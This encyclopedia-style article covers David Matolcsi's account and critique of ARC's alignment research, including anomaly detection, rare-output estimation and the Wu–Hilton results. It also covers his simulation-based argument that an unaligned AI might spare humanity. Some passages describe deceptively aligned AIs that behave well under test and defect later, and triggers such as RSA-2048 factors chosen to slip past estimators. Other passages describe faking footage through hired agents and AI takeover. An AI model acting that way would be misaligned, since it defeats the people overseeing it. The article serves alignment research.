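# David Matolcsi on ARC's alignment research, simulation arguments and decision theory

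## David Matolcsi and the research plan of the Alignment Research Center

David Matolcsi is a mathematician who writes on the discussion site LessWrong about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) and related questions in philosophy. From October 2023 to January 2025 he was a theoretical researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want of them. By the time he published his posts about ARC, he had moved to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, where he still worked in 2026. He notes in those posts that the views are his own. ARC once also had a team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, which is now the separate organisation METR. Matolcsi's writing about ARC does not concern that team.

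His earliest long argument on these subjects, from September 2024, is that even an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with what humans want) would have reason to spare humanity. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a sequence of three posts from 2025, describes his former employer's research plan and his reasons for doubting it. In a 2026 sequence, he asks where probabilities come from and how to make ethical decisions in a universe that may be infinite.

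In *pause at least after unipolarity*, a 2026 post about what governments should do, he predicts that one country or coalition will probably gain something like a worldwide monopoly on violence within the lifetime of people alive today. He would prefer that nations stop AI development before that happens. If they don't, he wants them to stop when it happens at the latest, because the race between great powers will no longer be an excuse to continue, and because an AI needs far less wisdom to keep the peace than to design a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability.

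Another post discusses a call for global coordination by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued for slowing how fast AI models improve so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

### Why he wrote about ARC

At ARC, Matolcsi noticed that the team had not written down many of the key questions it was working on. Outsiders, including potential job applicants, knew little about the plan. Shortly after joining, he volunteered to write it up, and ARC encouraged him. But ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, and the researcher Mark Xu understood the plan most fully, and Matolcsi repeatedly failed to present it in a way that sounded right to them. He kept putting the work off until he understood them better. He says he never fully did, and he blames his delay for much of ARC's public silence about its plan.

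There was no point in waiting after he left, since his memories were fading and ARC's thinking was moving on without him. He warns that the posts probably misrepresent Christiano and Xu in places, perhaps seriously. Where he knows of no solution to a problem, someone at ARC may have one that he failed to understand. But he is fairly sure that he would have learned of any simple and clearly convincing solution in a year of long conversations.

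ARC's reaction offers some reassurance on this point. It supported the writing even though much of it is critical, and one of its researchers replied that the posts do a good job of describing the plan and the usual objections. On its website, ARC recommends the sequence to readers who want the details of its vision and the case against it, and advises them to read at least the first section of its own overview beforehand. This doesn't confirm every detail, and the plan has changed since. Still, Matolcsi spent fifteen months at ARC, and his posts describe what it hoped to do around the start of 2025.

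### The diamond in the vault

ARC's plan grew out of a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge. Latent knowledge is information that an AI system has internally but does not report.

ARC's standard example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI controls the locks and other machinery, while its owners can only watch through cameras. They train it by rewarding it whenever the cameras show the diamond in its place. An AI that keeps thieves out earns the same reward as one that loses the diamond and hangs a photograph of it in front of the lens, and the owners can't tell the two apart from the footage. But the AI that hung the photograph presumably has information somewhere in its computation that the cameras aren't showing the real diamond, and the owners want to extract that information.

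The owners could train the AI to answer questions about the vault, but they can grade its answers only against what they can see. The answer "The diamond is safe" gets full marks both when the diamond is safe and when the cameras merely make it look safe. Training therefore rewards an AI that reports what a person watching the footage would believe as much as one that reports the truth.

Deceptive alignment raises the same difficulty in a more dangerous form. A deceptively aligned AI behaves well in training because doing so serves other goals, which it would pursue later. Such a guard might protect the diamond faithfully as long as it thinks people are testing it, then steal the diamond once it is in charge of a real vault. More tests of the same kind will not expose it, because it passes them. The honest guard and the deceptive one behave well for different reasons, and ARC wants a method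 that can identify those reasons.

### Explanations that fall short of proof

A mathematical proof that a neural network is safe would be ideal, but a proof has to be airtight, which is very hard to achieve for a network with billions of adjustable numbers. ARC hopes to use something less strict, which it calls a "heuristic explanation" or "heuristic argument". This is a formal but unproved argument for why a mathematical statement is true or why a neural network behaves as it does.

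Mathematicians have long used informal arguments of this kind. Matolcsi's central example is the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do, or 41 and 43. What convinces mathematicians is a short calculation. A whole number near n is prime with a chance of about 1/ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm; near a million, that is roughly one number in fourteen. Suppose that whether n is prime has no bearing on whether n + 2 is. Then both are prime with a chance of about 1/(ln n)², and adding up these chances for all n up to some large N gives an expected number of pairs of roughly

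N / (ln N)².

Since N grows faster than any power of its logarithm, the expected count grows without limit. So there ought to be infinitely many twin primes.

The calculation predicts about 6,250 pairs up to a million, but the true number is 8,169. The estimate is too low because it wrongly treats n being prime and n + 2 being prime as independent. If one number is odd, so is the other, and this makes a pair twice as likely as the simple estimate allows. Divisibility by 3 has the opposite effect and multiplies the chance by three quarters. Making the same kind of correction for every prime raises the estimate by a factor of about 1.32, to roughly 8,250 pairs, which is about one per cent too high.

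ARC starts from what it calls the presumption of independence, which means treating things as unrelated until someone points to a reason why they are related, and then correcting the estimate. Unlike a valid proof, a heuristic explanation can turn out to be wrong. For example, the first, crude version of the calculation, applied to n and n + 1, predicts infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes. Noticing that one of any two neighbours is even corrects the estimate to a single pair, 2 and 3.

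Logicians have developed a formal language for proofs that lets a computer check every step. No such language exists for arguments like the one about twin primes, and ARC aims to create one.

### The no-coincidence principle

ARC's plan requires that the facts it wants to explain have explanations. It therefore relies on the no-coincidence principle, which Matolcsi describes as the cornerstone of the whole plan. This is the conjecture that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the statement of the fact. Such an explanation would be a heuristic argument in the formal language that ARC hopes to build. The twin prime conjecture fits the principle well, because it takes one line to state and its heuristic argument takes only a few more, even though any proof is likely to be very long and complicated.

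The evidence for the principle comes from many famous theorems and conjectures that the team examined. For nearly all of them, the team found an explanation that did not feel much more complex than the statement. This judgment is intuitive, because the language for writing such explanations does not exist yet and so nobody can measure their length.

The principle can be applied to AI as well as to prime numbers, because a neural network is a mathematical object. It is a very long formula whose constants, called weights, are set by training. "This network gives the right answer on 85 per cent of the inputs from a given distribution" is therefore a mathematical statement, and a surprising one, because a network with random weights would not do this. If the principle is true, the network's success has an explanation not much longer than the statement itself. The statement includes the whole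 network, so the explanation would be roughly on the network's scale. This limit on length matters because an explanation vastly larger than the network would be of no practical use.

### Building an explanation during training

ARC plans to find such an explanation by the same kind of automated search that produces the network, rather than write it by hand.

Developers train a network by choosing a loss function, which measures how badly the network is doing, and adjusting the weights in many small steps to reduce that loss. ARC would add another loss function to measure how well a candidate explanation accounts for the network's behaviour, and would improve the explanation in parallel with the network. The search for the explanation would use the same method as training, whether that is gradient descent, the usual choice, or something more exotic. Running the two side by side is meant to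 keep the search feasible. Training finds the behaviour bit by bit, so if explanations are no harder to find than the behaviour they explain, the search should be able to keep up with training.

The search gets a budget, set as a percentage of the computing power used for training. Developers would spend this extra computing power for the sake of safety, and ARC hopes the percentage will be small. The search would start with whatever is easiest to explain and matters most according to the loss function. By the time the budget runs out, it should have covered every part of the model's behaviour where deception could go unnoticed.

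A language model is first trained for a long time only to predict the next piece of text, and is trained for specific jobs, such as guarding a vault, later. The explanation would have to begin in that first phase, when it would account for why the model predicts text well. It would also have to be rich enough that, when later training turns the general model into a guard, a modest amount of further work turns the general explanation into one of why the cameras keep showing a diamond. The hope rests on an analogy with the model itself, whose general abilities need only limited extra training to become specific ones.

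No human would understand the finished explanation. ARC intends this, because it wants a method that still works for models too large and strange for people to follow, so the method can't depend on people reading the results. The plan differs in this way from most mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the insides of neural networks to learn how they work, but is otherwise close to it. Matolcsi used to describe his job as basically interpretability done in a more principled way, which he hoped would be easier to automate and scale up.

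The day-to-day work was much smaller in scale. In Matolcsi's last half-year at ARC, one of the main projects studied small networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The researchers tried to explain why these networks do well and to calculate their accuracy analytically. They could then check the result by running a network on many random lists.

### What the explanations are for

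If no human can read an explanation, a machine has to be able to use it. ARC has two uses in mind, mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) and low probability estimation (LPE), and would like both.

MAD means flagging cases where a model's output looks good for a different reason than usual. Suppose the search has produced an explanation of why the cameras showed the diamond throughout training. It would never be put into words, but roughly, it might be that the doors kept intruders out, the diamond stayed on its stand, and light from it reached the lens. Then the AI proposes a new plan, and the predicted footage again shows the diamond. An automatic check tests whether the old explanation covers the new case. If the plan involves putting a photograph in front of the lens, it does not, because the footage no longer depends on the diamond being there. The check raises an alarm, and the owners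 can refuse the plan without understanding it. A deceptively aligned guard would trigger the same alarm when it stopped protecting the diamond and started faking the footage.

LPE means estimating the probability of an output that is too rare to appear in any practical number of samples. A deceptive AI might wait for a particular signal before it acts, such as a sign that a coup is under way, and testers might never produce that signal. Ordinary testing gives little information about such cases, because a model that causes a disaster once in a billion uses would usually get through a million trials without causing one.

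An explanation of the model's inner workings could do better. Suppose a model does something terrible only when two of its internal features are active together, and each is active on one input in a million. In a billion test inputs, each feature will be active about a thousand times, but the two will almost certainly never be active together. Someone who knows how the model works can multiply the two probabilities to get one in a trillion. As with the primes, this estimate assumes the features are independent. If the explanation shows that the same kind of input activates both, the true probability may be far higher, and the estimate has to be raised.

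Estimating the chance of a catastrophe requires defining what counts as one. In much of its theoretical work during Matolcsi's last half-year, ARC assumed it had a catastrophe detector, a program that reliably judges whether a proposed action is catastrophic but is too slow to run on every action. (A fast one would remove the problem, since developers could use it as a filter.) The detector could be a weaker, trusted model with enough time to reason at great length about a single action of a stronger, untrusted model. ARC would then join the stronger model and the detector into one large network and try to explain why this network so rarely outputs "catastrophic". ARC hoped that tracing back from that output would lead the search to the parts of the stronger model where any deception would be, so that it spent no effort on the rest. ARC thought someone might really build such a detector,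 but mostly treated it as a temporary assumption, to be dropped once it had learned enough from the easier problem.

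## His objections to ARC's plan and ARC's replies

Matolcsi suspects that a few parts of ARC's plan are impossible in principle. More often he objects that ARC wants to build something enormous and has almost nothing so far. He compared the work to building a bridge across the Atlantic, where colleagues who studied tiny networks were laying bricks in Liverpool, and those who discussed how to use explanations that nobody could yet describe were laying the road in New York.

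### Facts with no explanation inside the model

Matolcsi had concerns about the no-coincidence principle even within pure mathematics. The most difficult case he raised for it was the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, and the conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by 4. When he wrote in 2025, mathematicians overwhelmingly believed the conjecture, but nobody had proved it and the team at ARC could find no simple argument for it.

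The presumption of independence even gives the wrong answer here. Two random rows of even length n agree in exactly half their places with a chance of about √(2/πn), and a grid has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of rows. The product of these chances shrinks faster than the number of possible grids, 2^(n²), grows, so the expected count falls towards zero for large n. Yet mathematicians can construct such grids for every power of two and many other sizes. ARC has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found. A proof would not help ARC much unless it came with a short explanation.

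A further difficulty is that neural networks learn from data. Given the word "Barack", GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, continues with "Obama". The reasons lie in American political history, which is outside the network, so within the model this is an empirical regularity, a pattern learned from data that has no further explanation. Any explanation of GPT-2 has to take some facts like this as given. But if it can take any fact as given, it can also treat "the model behaves nicely whenever a prompt asks it to" as a brute fact about the data, and so could miss deception.

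In early 2025 ARC did not plan to draw a sharp line between facts to accept as they are and facts to break down further. It hoped to find a loss function that would direct the search's limited resources to the right questions, a problem the team called capacity allocation. The language used to write explanations would have to treat "Obama follows Barack" almost as an axiom. If the model was scheming, the language would also have to make it easy to split the model's good behaviour into two smaller facts, that it wants power and that acting nicely in tests helps it get power. Matolcsi knew of no good plan for constructing such a language.

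As an example of what could go wrong, Matolcsi describes a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. A search that rewards better explanations might therefore use its compute to rediscover Newton's physics, which the model never learned and never uses. There is no limit to how much compute such work could take, so the search could run out before it reached anything to do with deception.

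Matolcsi never understood what it would mean to explain only what the model itself "knows", which is the obvious remedy. The idea makes little sense for the small network that finds the second-largest number in a list, and it gets harder to apply when a model relies on things outside itself. If an AI answers questions by searching the web, its success depends partly on what is on the web, which no one can read off its weights.

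He also worries about explanations that appeal to goals. He expects food in the shop tomorrow because competent people have the job of stacking the shelves, and he doesn't need to know how they do it. An explanation of a complicated plan will need similar appeals to competence and goals. But "the guard is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" is true of both the honest guard and the one with the photograph.

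One commenter answered that training already solves a similar problem, since a network learns which facts to memorise and which to derive from something deeper without being told. The commenter argued that a search run closely enough in parallel with training would accept as brute facts only what training treats that way, and that deliberate deception is not such a fact. Matolcsi was unconvinced, because training has to find whatever predicts the data well, while ARC's search has to uncover scheming even when the scheming doesn't improve the model's performance, and ignore countless other details that are equally irrelevant to performance.

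The ARC researcher who had praised the posts hoped at first to postpone the question. He argued that a formal framework for heuristic arguments that worked on neural networks would probably be useful for something, even if the larger plan failed. After talking to others, he conceded that no realistic application to alignment could avoid empirical regularities, since any model worth worrying about learns from real data. He still thought it would be easier to work out what an explanation is first.

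### ARC's answer in 2026

Christiano, who has since returned to ARC as its executive director, gave a bolder answer in a 2026 comment, saying that ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, if losing its queen makes a chess program 96.2 per cent less likely to beat a particular opponent, ARC wants to calculate that figure from the programs, more accurately than by playing a batch of games. When Matolcsi was writing, ARC expected to treat even some logical facts as inexplicable, such as the chess rule of thumb that a queen is worth nine pawns. Christiano agreed that this was alarming, because "the model tells the truth" might then count as inexplicable too.

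The new proposal is a family of estimators, written

G_m(X | π).

Here X is the quantity to estimate, m is the amount of computation allowed, and π is advice about how the system works. π can be empty for a network with random weights, because such a network has no structure to describe. ARC hopes that a single π of roughly a trillion parameters will help with any typical question about a trained network with a trillion parameters. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may need up to n more bits of advice.

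This is meant to remove the need for capacity allocation. The search no longer has to select which behaviours to explain, because π records whatever structure training put into the network. Endless unimportant details remain, but the estimator handles them by computing for longer.

ARC would still have to learn facts about the world from data, much as the model does, by training something to predict. It would then take those facts as given while explaining the network's computation. Christiano admits that this brings back a version of capacity allocation, since someone must decide which facts about the data to learn. He wants roughly the ones the AI learned, and prefers simple facts to complicated ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model, while "this model always behaves nicely when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that looks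 for simple facts should not adopt it.

He mostly agreed with Matolcsi about AIs that build other AIs. An aligned AI might fail to align its successor, and ARC's plan doesn't guarantee that it would succeed.

Christiano's reply makes the goal clearer. It also means that if ARC can't explain a network that runs in a closed computational setting, it can't attribute the failure to empirical regularities. But the reply only describes what an estimator should do and doesn't supply one for trained networks. Christiano says the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. Matolcsi thanked him for the update and said he was no longer close enough to the work to argue the point.

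### Nanobots and half-finished tampering

MAD has to distinguish tricks from harmless novelties. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, the second post of the sequence, Matolcsi imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond. The AI guard builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, so the diamond falls back into place before leaving the vault. The guard has done its job honestly, but nothing like this happened in training. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any check could accept this as the usual reason the camera shows a diamond and still object to a photograph placed in front of the lens.

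Others at ARC agreed that there would be false alarms, but expected them only in outlandish cases. Matolcsi thought that a robber with a slightly unfamiliar drill might trigger one. He also doubted that the disagreement meant much, since nobody had an algorithm to evaluate.

ARC's proposed fix relies on half-finished tampering giving an inconsistent picture. Suppose a powerful predictor can forecast the camera footage from a plan. The check removes some of the plan's steps and runs the predictor again. If an honest plan loses the step in which the guard locks the door, the robber may get in, and every camera will show an empty stand. If a plan to fake the footage loses half its steps, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty stand. The check rejects any plan that would produce contradictory footage if only part of it were carried out.

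Matolcsi calls this clever. One mild doubt is that the number of possible part-plans doubles with every step, but he expects an efficient search could handle this. A more serious problem is that the robber might also tamper with the cameras. An honest guard would defend all of them, and removing half of its steps would leave half the cameras exposed, so an honest plan would fail the check. ARC had no answer to this, though he thought the proposal had worse problems.

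He was more worried that the fix had little to do with the rest of ARC's research. Researchers can already delete parts of a plan or add noise to a model's internal activity and watch for contradictions. He thinks these experiments, sometimes called "getting the AI drunk", are very promising, but they don't require heuristic explanations. ARC thought a good explanation would allow more principled deletions, but as far as he knew, nobody had worked out how.

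His other main doubt is about delegation. An AI could hire people to fake the footage, or build another AI to do it. Carrying out half of the hiring would not produce half-faked footage, because either the person does the whole job or nothing happens. ARC might instead delete parts of the explanation, such as "the hired people will tamper with the second camera". But the explanation of an honest plan also contains facts such as "gravity is constant", and Matolcsi had no idea what footage a predictor should forecast if that fact were deleted.

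A deceptive AI that turns on its owners poses another problem, because it may be acting for the same reason as in training, to gain power.

ARC has moved away from MAD more than it has answered these objections. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, wrote in his 2026 overview *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that MAD is "mostly on the back burner", and he lists it as an optional part of the plan. Nobody has turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Winer, who was speaking for himself, could not begin to explain how it would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

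### Estimating what is too rare to sample

LPE is still central to the plan, and Matolcsi was even more sceptical of it. In *Low Probability Estimation*, the third post, he supposes that an AI turns dangerous only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind all at once. Testers can afford 10,000 samples, and each property appears in two of them. If the three are independent, the chance of all three together is

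(2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹²,

or eight in a trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may well write untrue ones too. If a tenth of the unkind prompts were also untrue, and a tenth of those were also unnecessary, the real chance would be two in a million, which is 250,000 times higher.

This correlation is in what people write, so studying the network can reveal it only if the network has learned it. ARC held that it needs to know such things only as well as the model has learned them. Matolcsi found that reasonable for catching a schemer, but it gives up on the more ordinary use of telling a developer how often users will provoke a model into strange behaviour, since the model usually has not learned this.

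Developers could also use the estimate as a training signal. An attacker would look for kinds of input on which the estimated risk is high, and training would push the estimate down. Matolcsi liked simpler forms of the idea, but objected that a scheming AI could defeat it by choosing the right trigger for its misbehaviour. In an old example from Christiano, the AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody can yet factorise. The correct factors have an astronomically small chance of appearing in any distribution of inputs that people can write down today, so the estimate's error would hide the danger. ARC acknowledged the problem and hoped that more sophisticated versions of LPE could address it.

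His biggest worry was whether LPE works at all. To show how hard the task is, he asked for the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random English words, writes at least a hundred words ending in "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that he couldn't see how anyone would add up their probabilities.

The experimental evidence in 2025 was discouraging. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ARC's approach on language models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. They tried to estimate how often a model would choose a particular next token (a word or piece of a word). Matolcsi contributed some theory at an intermediate stage. Wu and Hilton used eight kinds of random input, including strings of Python code and of English words, and usually 256 target tokens for each.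 Every target had a true probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. The methods being tested could use only about 65,000 runs.

ARC's method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the network's internal activity just before the output and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Finally, it counts how many of these would produce the target token.

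Its main competitor was importance sampling, which draws inputs that are more likely to trigger the target and then corrects for this. One version adjusts each input token separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs and can account for interactions between tokens.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An exact estimate scores zero, one that is ten times too high scores about 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores about 6.7. Before scoring, they adjusted each method's outputs with a fitted curve, partly because many estimates were exactly zero. Averaged over the eight kinds of input, the losses were:

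| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| ARC's independence method | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

ARC's method did better than a constant guess but worse than both kinds of importance sampling at every size. It achieved about 70 per cent of the best method's improvement over the constant guess on the one-layer model, but only about 40 per cent on the four-layer model. With more samples, its score improved but levelled off at a worse value than importance sampling reached. Wu and Hilton attribute this to a poor assumption of independence.

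ARC remained interested in the approach because importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the rare output. If a program scrambles its input with a secure hash function, finding an input that gives a chosen output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. A search could likewise fail to find a well-hidden signal that an AI is waiting for.

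A later experiment by researchers outside ARC suggests that the independence assumption can be replaced. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) also used a network's internal activity, but they estimated the chance of a rare output through a series of thresholds, each fairly likely to be passed once the previous one has been. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method beat the strongest baseline on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. ARC's older method could still do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tends to guess too high. Parulekar and Liu also point out that the fitted curve in the earlier experiment relied on the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

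### Beating sampling on random networks

ARC has since organised its research around the matching sampling principle (MSP), the conjecture that an estimate computed from a network's structure can do at least as well as random sampling. The estimate has to be "mechanistic", a term ARC doesn't define precisely. The working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

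Winer illustrates the rule by asking for the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, roughly a billion, where a number scores +1 if it has an even count of prime factors and −1 if the count is odd. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. Sampling puts the average at 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that the scores are balanced and unrelated, so the checked numbers are no evidence about the rest. It divides the surplus of 40 by the whole billion and gets about 0.00000004.

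ARC's main success so far is an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer feeds the next. The algorithm takes a network's weights and estimates its average output over random inputs drawn from a bell curve. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs, which are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution, beginning with its mean and variance. From these it calculates the cumulants of the first layer's activity, then the second layer's, and so on to the output. It takes less computation than sampling to reach a given accuracy, averaged over random choices of the weights. ARC has also worked on estimates involving random products and launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random perceptrons.

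This is real progress on the complaint that ARC had no method that beat sampling. But a network with random weights has learned nothing and cannot be deceptive. Analyzing a trained network requires advice about its structure, and Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of that kind. He also thinks ARC will have to watch the structure form during training, because finished weights could in principle be scrambled beyond analysis. Matolcsi had objected in 2025 that this could be impractical, since a company that keeps building on an old model might have to train a new one from scratch before ARC could help. Winer reports that ARC has spent very little time on real-world data, though he now sees a series of well-defined technical questions there.

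### The odds and a test

Matolcsi gives the ambitious plan a chance of about 0 per cent. He knows that this may sound overconfident, but with so much at stake, he would have stayed at ARC if his estimate had been any higher. He says his colleagues usually gave it 10 to 20 per cent. In 2026 Christiano estimated a chance of about 10 per cent that ARC would reach its most ambitious goals before AI made its researchers obsolete. He considers those goals worth pursuing as a backup. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports from a podcast interview that Christiano has doubts about other methods too, and gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

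Even so, Matolcsi saw a decent chance that the research would produce some useful technique along the way. His example was the sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking a network's activity into simpler features, which came out of interpretability research done without a complete plan for alignment. He had more hope of getting such techniques from MAD, which ARC has largely set aside, than from LPE.

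He also said he would have hope for the larger plan if ARC found one method that explains several networks doing different algorithmic tasks. ARC has not met this test. Its perceptron algorithm covers a whole class of networks, but the algorithm beats sampling on average over random weights, and networks with random weights don't perform any task. Winer writes that continued failure to find good toy examples of structure would be "a huge red flag". Christiano thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

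## Why an unaligned AI might spare humanity

If no one solves alignment in time, an unaligned AI may take control of the world. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) argues that the AI would still have a selfish reason to leave people alive. He posted the argument on 29 September 2024, while he still worked at ARC.

Suppose humanity, or a species like it, builds a superintelligence that shares its aims, and then settles a large part of the universe. That civilisation could use a little of its wealth to simulate worlds like today's Earth, where people are about to build a powerful AI. In each simulation, it would let an unaligned AI take over, then reward the AI in the real universe if it spared the simulated humans. An AI that has just taken over the real Earth can't tell that it isn't in one of these simulations, so it has a reason to spare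 the real humans too.

### The offer

To win the prize, the AI has to prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival and otherwise leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years, stepping in only to stop them from wiping themselves out. It also has to rewrite its own code so that neither it nor any successor will ever harm them. It must make this change early, before it is clever enough to work out whether its world is real. Afterwards it may conquer the rest of the universe. The further it expands, the less likely a simulation will seem, since few simulators would bother to simulate so much space, but its rewritten code will still prevent it from harming people.

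The simulators check the AI's work and give it 10 planets in the real universe, to use however it likes, as long as it doesn't torture anyone. If the AI harms people, or starts testing whether it is in a simulation before binding itself, they stop it, and it can then expect at most a computer to run on.

Creating whole worlds raises an ethical problem, since their inhabitants might suffer. Matolcsi would prefer to fill them with unconscious copies of people or with willing actors. If neither were possible, he would give the inhabitants an afterlife good enough to make them glad they existed. He can't avoid the problem for the AI itself, because if simulators refused to create conscious AIs, a conscious AI would know it was in the real world.

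He does not claim the idea is original. Rolf Nelson proposed an early version on an internet message board in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later discussed it as "anthropic capture" in his book *Superintelligence*. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) quotes Nelson's promise that, if people built a friendly AI, he would have it simulate the rogue AIs that might have arisen instead and switch off any that destroyed their simulated humans. In case this was the wrong promise, he also promised to ask the friendly AI in 2050 which promise would have worked best, and to act as if he had made that one. In *Things that could go wrong* (2007), Nelson acknowledged that the plan could fail, since a rogue AI might destroy the world before it ever thought about simulations.

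Instead of deterrence, which Nelson relied on, Matolcsi proposes an acausal trade, meaning cooperation between parties who cannot communicate but can each predict what the other would do. People in worlds where alignment succeeded give planets to the AIs they simulate, and AIs in worlds where it failed each give up the Earth. Both sides can gain because they value planets differently. Many people would give up ten distant planets to save one with everybody they love on it. An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible, the field's stock example of an arbitrary goal, would rather have ten planets than one.

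### What the AI stands to gain

Take an AI that values every planet equally. If it complies inside a simulation it gains 10 planets, and if it complies in the real world it loses one. Let p be its credence that it is in a simulation of this kind. Complying pays when

10p > 1 − p, that is, when p > 1/11,

or about 9 per cent. If the AI gives the simulators only an even chance of keeping their word, the threshold rises to 1/6.

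Simulators can raise p by running more simulations. In an example from Matolcsi, half of all civilisations align their AI, and each of these runs two simulations of a takeover. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so an AI that knows only this should set p at 2/3. If a share s of civilisations succeed and each runs N simulations, then

p = sN / (sN + 1 − s),

and the condition for complying becomes 10N > (1 − s)/s. On the left is the total number of planets that each successful civilisation gives away, and on the right is the number of failures for every success. An AI of this kind therefore responds to the total payment. Giving ten planets to each of a million AIs has the same effect as giving ten million to one.

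However, the AI might lose more than the Earth by sparing humanity, because doing so could delay its expansion into space. The fastest way to start expanding might be to turn the whole planet into a factory for probes, which would kill everyone on it. Every year of delay puts some galaxies permanently out of reach. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the reachable universe shrinks by one part in 5 billion a year. Allowing for rival aliens who might claim territory in the meantime, he puts the loss at no more than one part in 100 million.

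Matolcsi thinks people would readily give up one part in 10 million of the universe to cover it. If each simulated AI receives that much, the threshold for a one-year delay is again 1/11, because the AI again receives ten times what it loses. A two-year delay raises the threshold to 1/6. But the simulators can no longer raise p without giving up much more, since giving one part in 10 million to each of a million AIs would use up a tenth of the universe. If they give up only one part in 10 million in total, the share of civilisations that succeed must itself be above 1/11.

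Assuming that all the civilisations have equally large universes to spend, each successful one would have to pay more than the following amounts:

| Share that succeed | To save one planet | To cover a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 planet | 1 part in 100 million |
| 1 in 11 | 10 planets | 1 part in 10 million |
| 1 in 100 | 99 planets | about 1 part in a million |
| 1 in a billion | about a billion planets | about 10 universes |

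The scheme is very robust if the AI only has to give up a planet, because a civilisation with billions of galaxies can spare a billion planets in return. It is much less robust if the AI has to wait, because the compensation could then amount to ten universes, which nobody could provide.

### Seventy-five coincidences

Matolcsi spends much of the post answering Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about alignment. In an essay that LessWrong featured in 2022, Soares had argued that decision theory gives no reason to expect anything nice from an unaligned AI. Matolcsi agrees with him that people with today's technology can't build a convincing simulation, that they can't get half the universe in exchange for less than half a universe, and that they shouldn't threaten simulated AIs with torture. But he argues that people in worlds where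 alignment succeeded could still offer an AI more than they want from it in return. In the comments on his essay, Soares had grudgingly granted that such an offer might work, then given reasons to doubt it.

His main reason was that a 20 per cent chance of success doesn't mean that 20 per cent of worlds succeed. On the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, the world constantly splits into branches, all of them real. Someone may be unsure whether humanity will solve alignment because they don't know how hard the problem is, but its difficulty is the same in every branch. If it is too hard for a civilisation like this one, almost all the branches fail together. The exceptions need a run of lucky quantum events, and each event with even odds halves their share of reality. If success takes 75 such events, the surviving branches' share is 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 3 in 10²³. Even if the survivors offered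 all their matter in trade, they would struggle to secure a single star for the failed branches.

Matolcsi replied that the same offer could come from a branch that split off 200 years ago, as long as its civilisation was similar enough for people's thinking here to be evidence about what it would do. Soares saw a trade-off between recent and older branches. The people in recent branches are nearly the same as the people who die, and so would care about saving them in particular, but almost all of those branches fail too. Older branches may do better, but their inhabitants have a vast number of other doomed populations to rescue.

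Matolcsi also thought the 2⁻⁷⁵ figure was inconsistent with Soares's career. Quantum accidents determine which children people conceive, so they determined whether Soares was born. If the accidents of the past 50 years could change the chance of success by no more than 2⁻⁷⁵, his life's work could not change it by more than that, and he would do more good buying bed nets against malaria. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argued that if a world without Soares were even one part in 10 billion more likely to lose control to AI, a single accident around the time of his birth could change the chance of success by vastly more than 2⁻⁷⁵.

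Soares agreed that accidents matter far more the earlier they happen. He had given 75 bits of luck as the point at which the survivors could no longer trade for a star, not as his estimate of the odds. He still guessed that a doomed Earth would need more than 75 bits from today, though he hadn't thought about it in detail. He works on AI safety for the worlds where the outcome isn't already settled.

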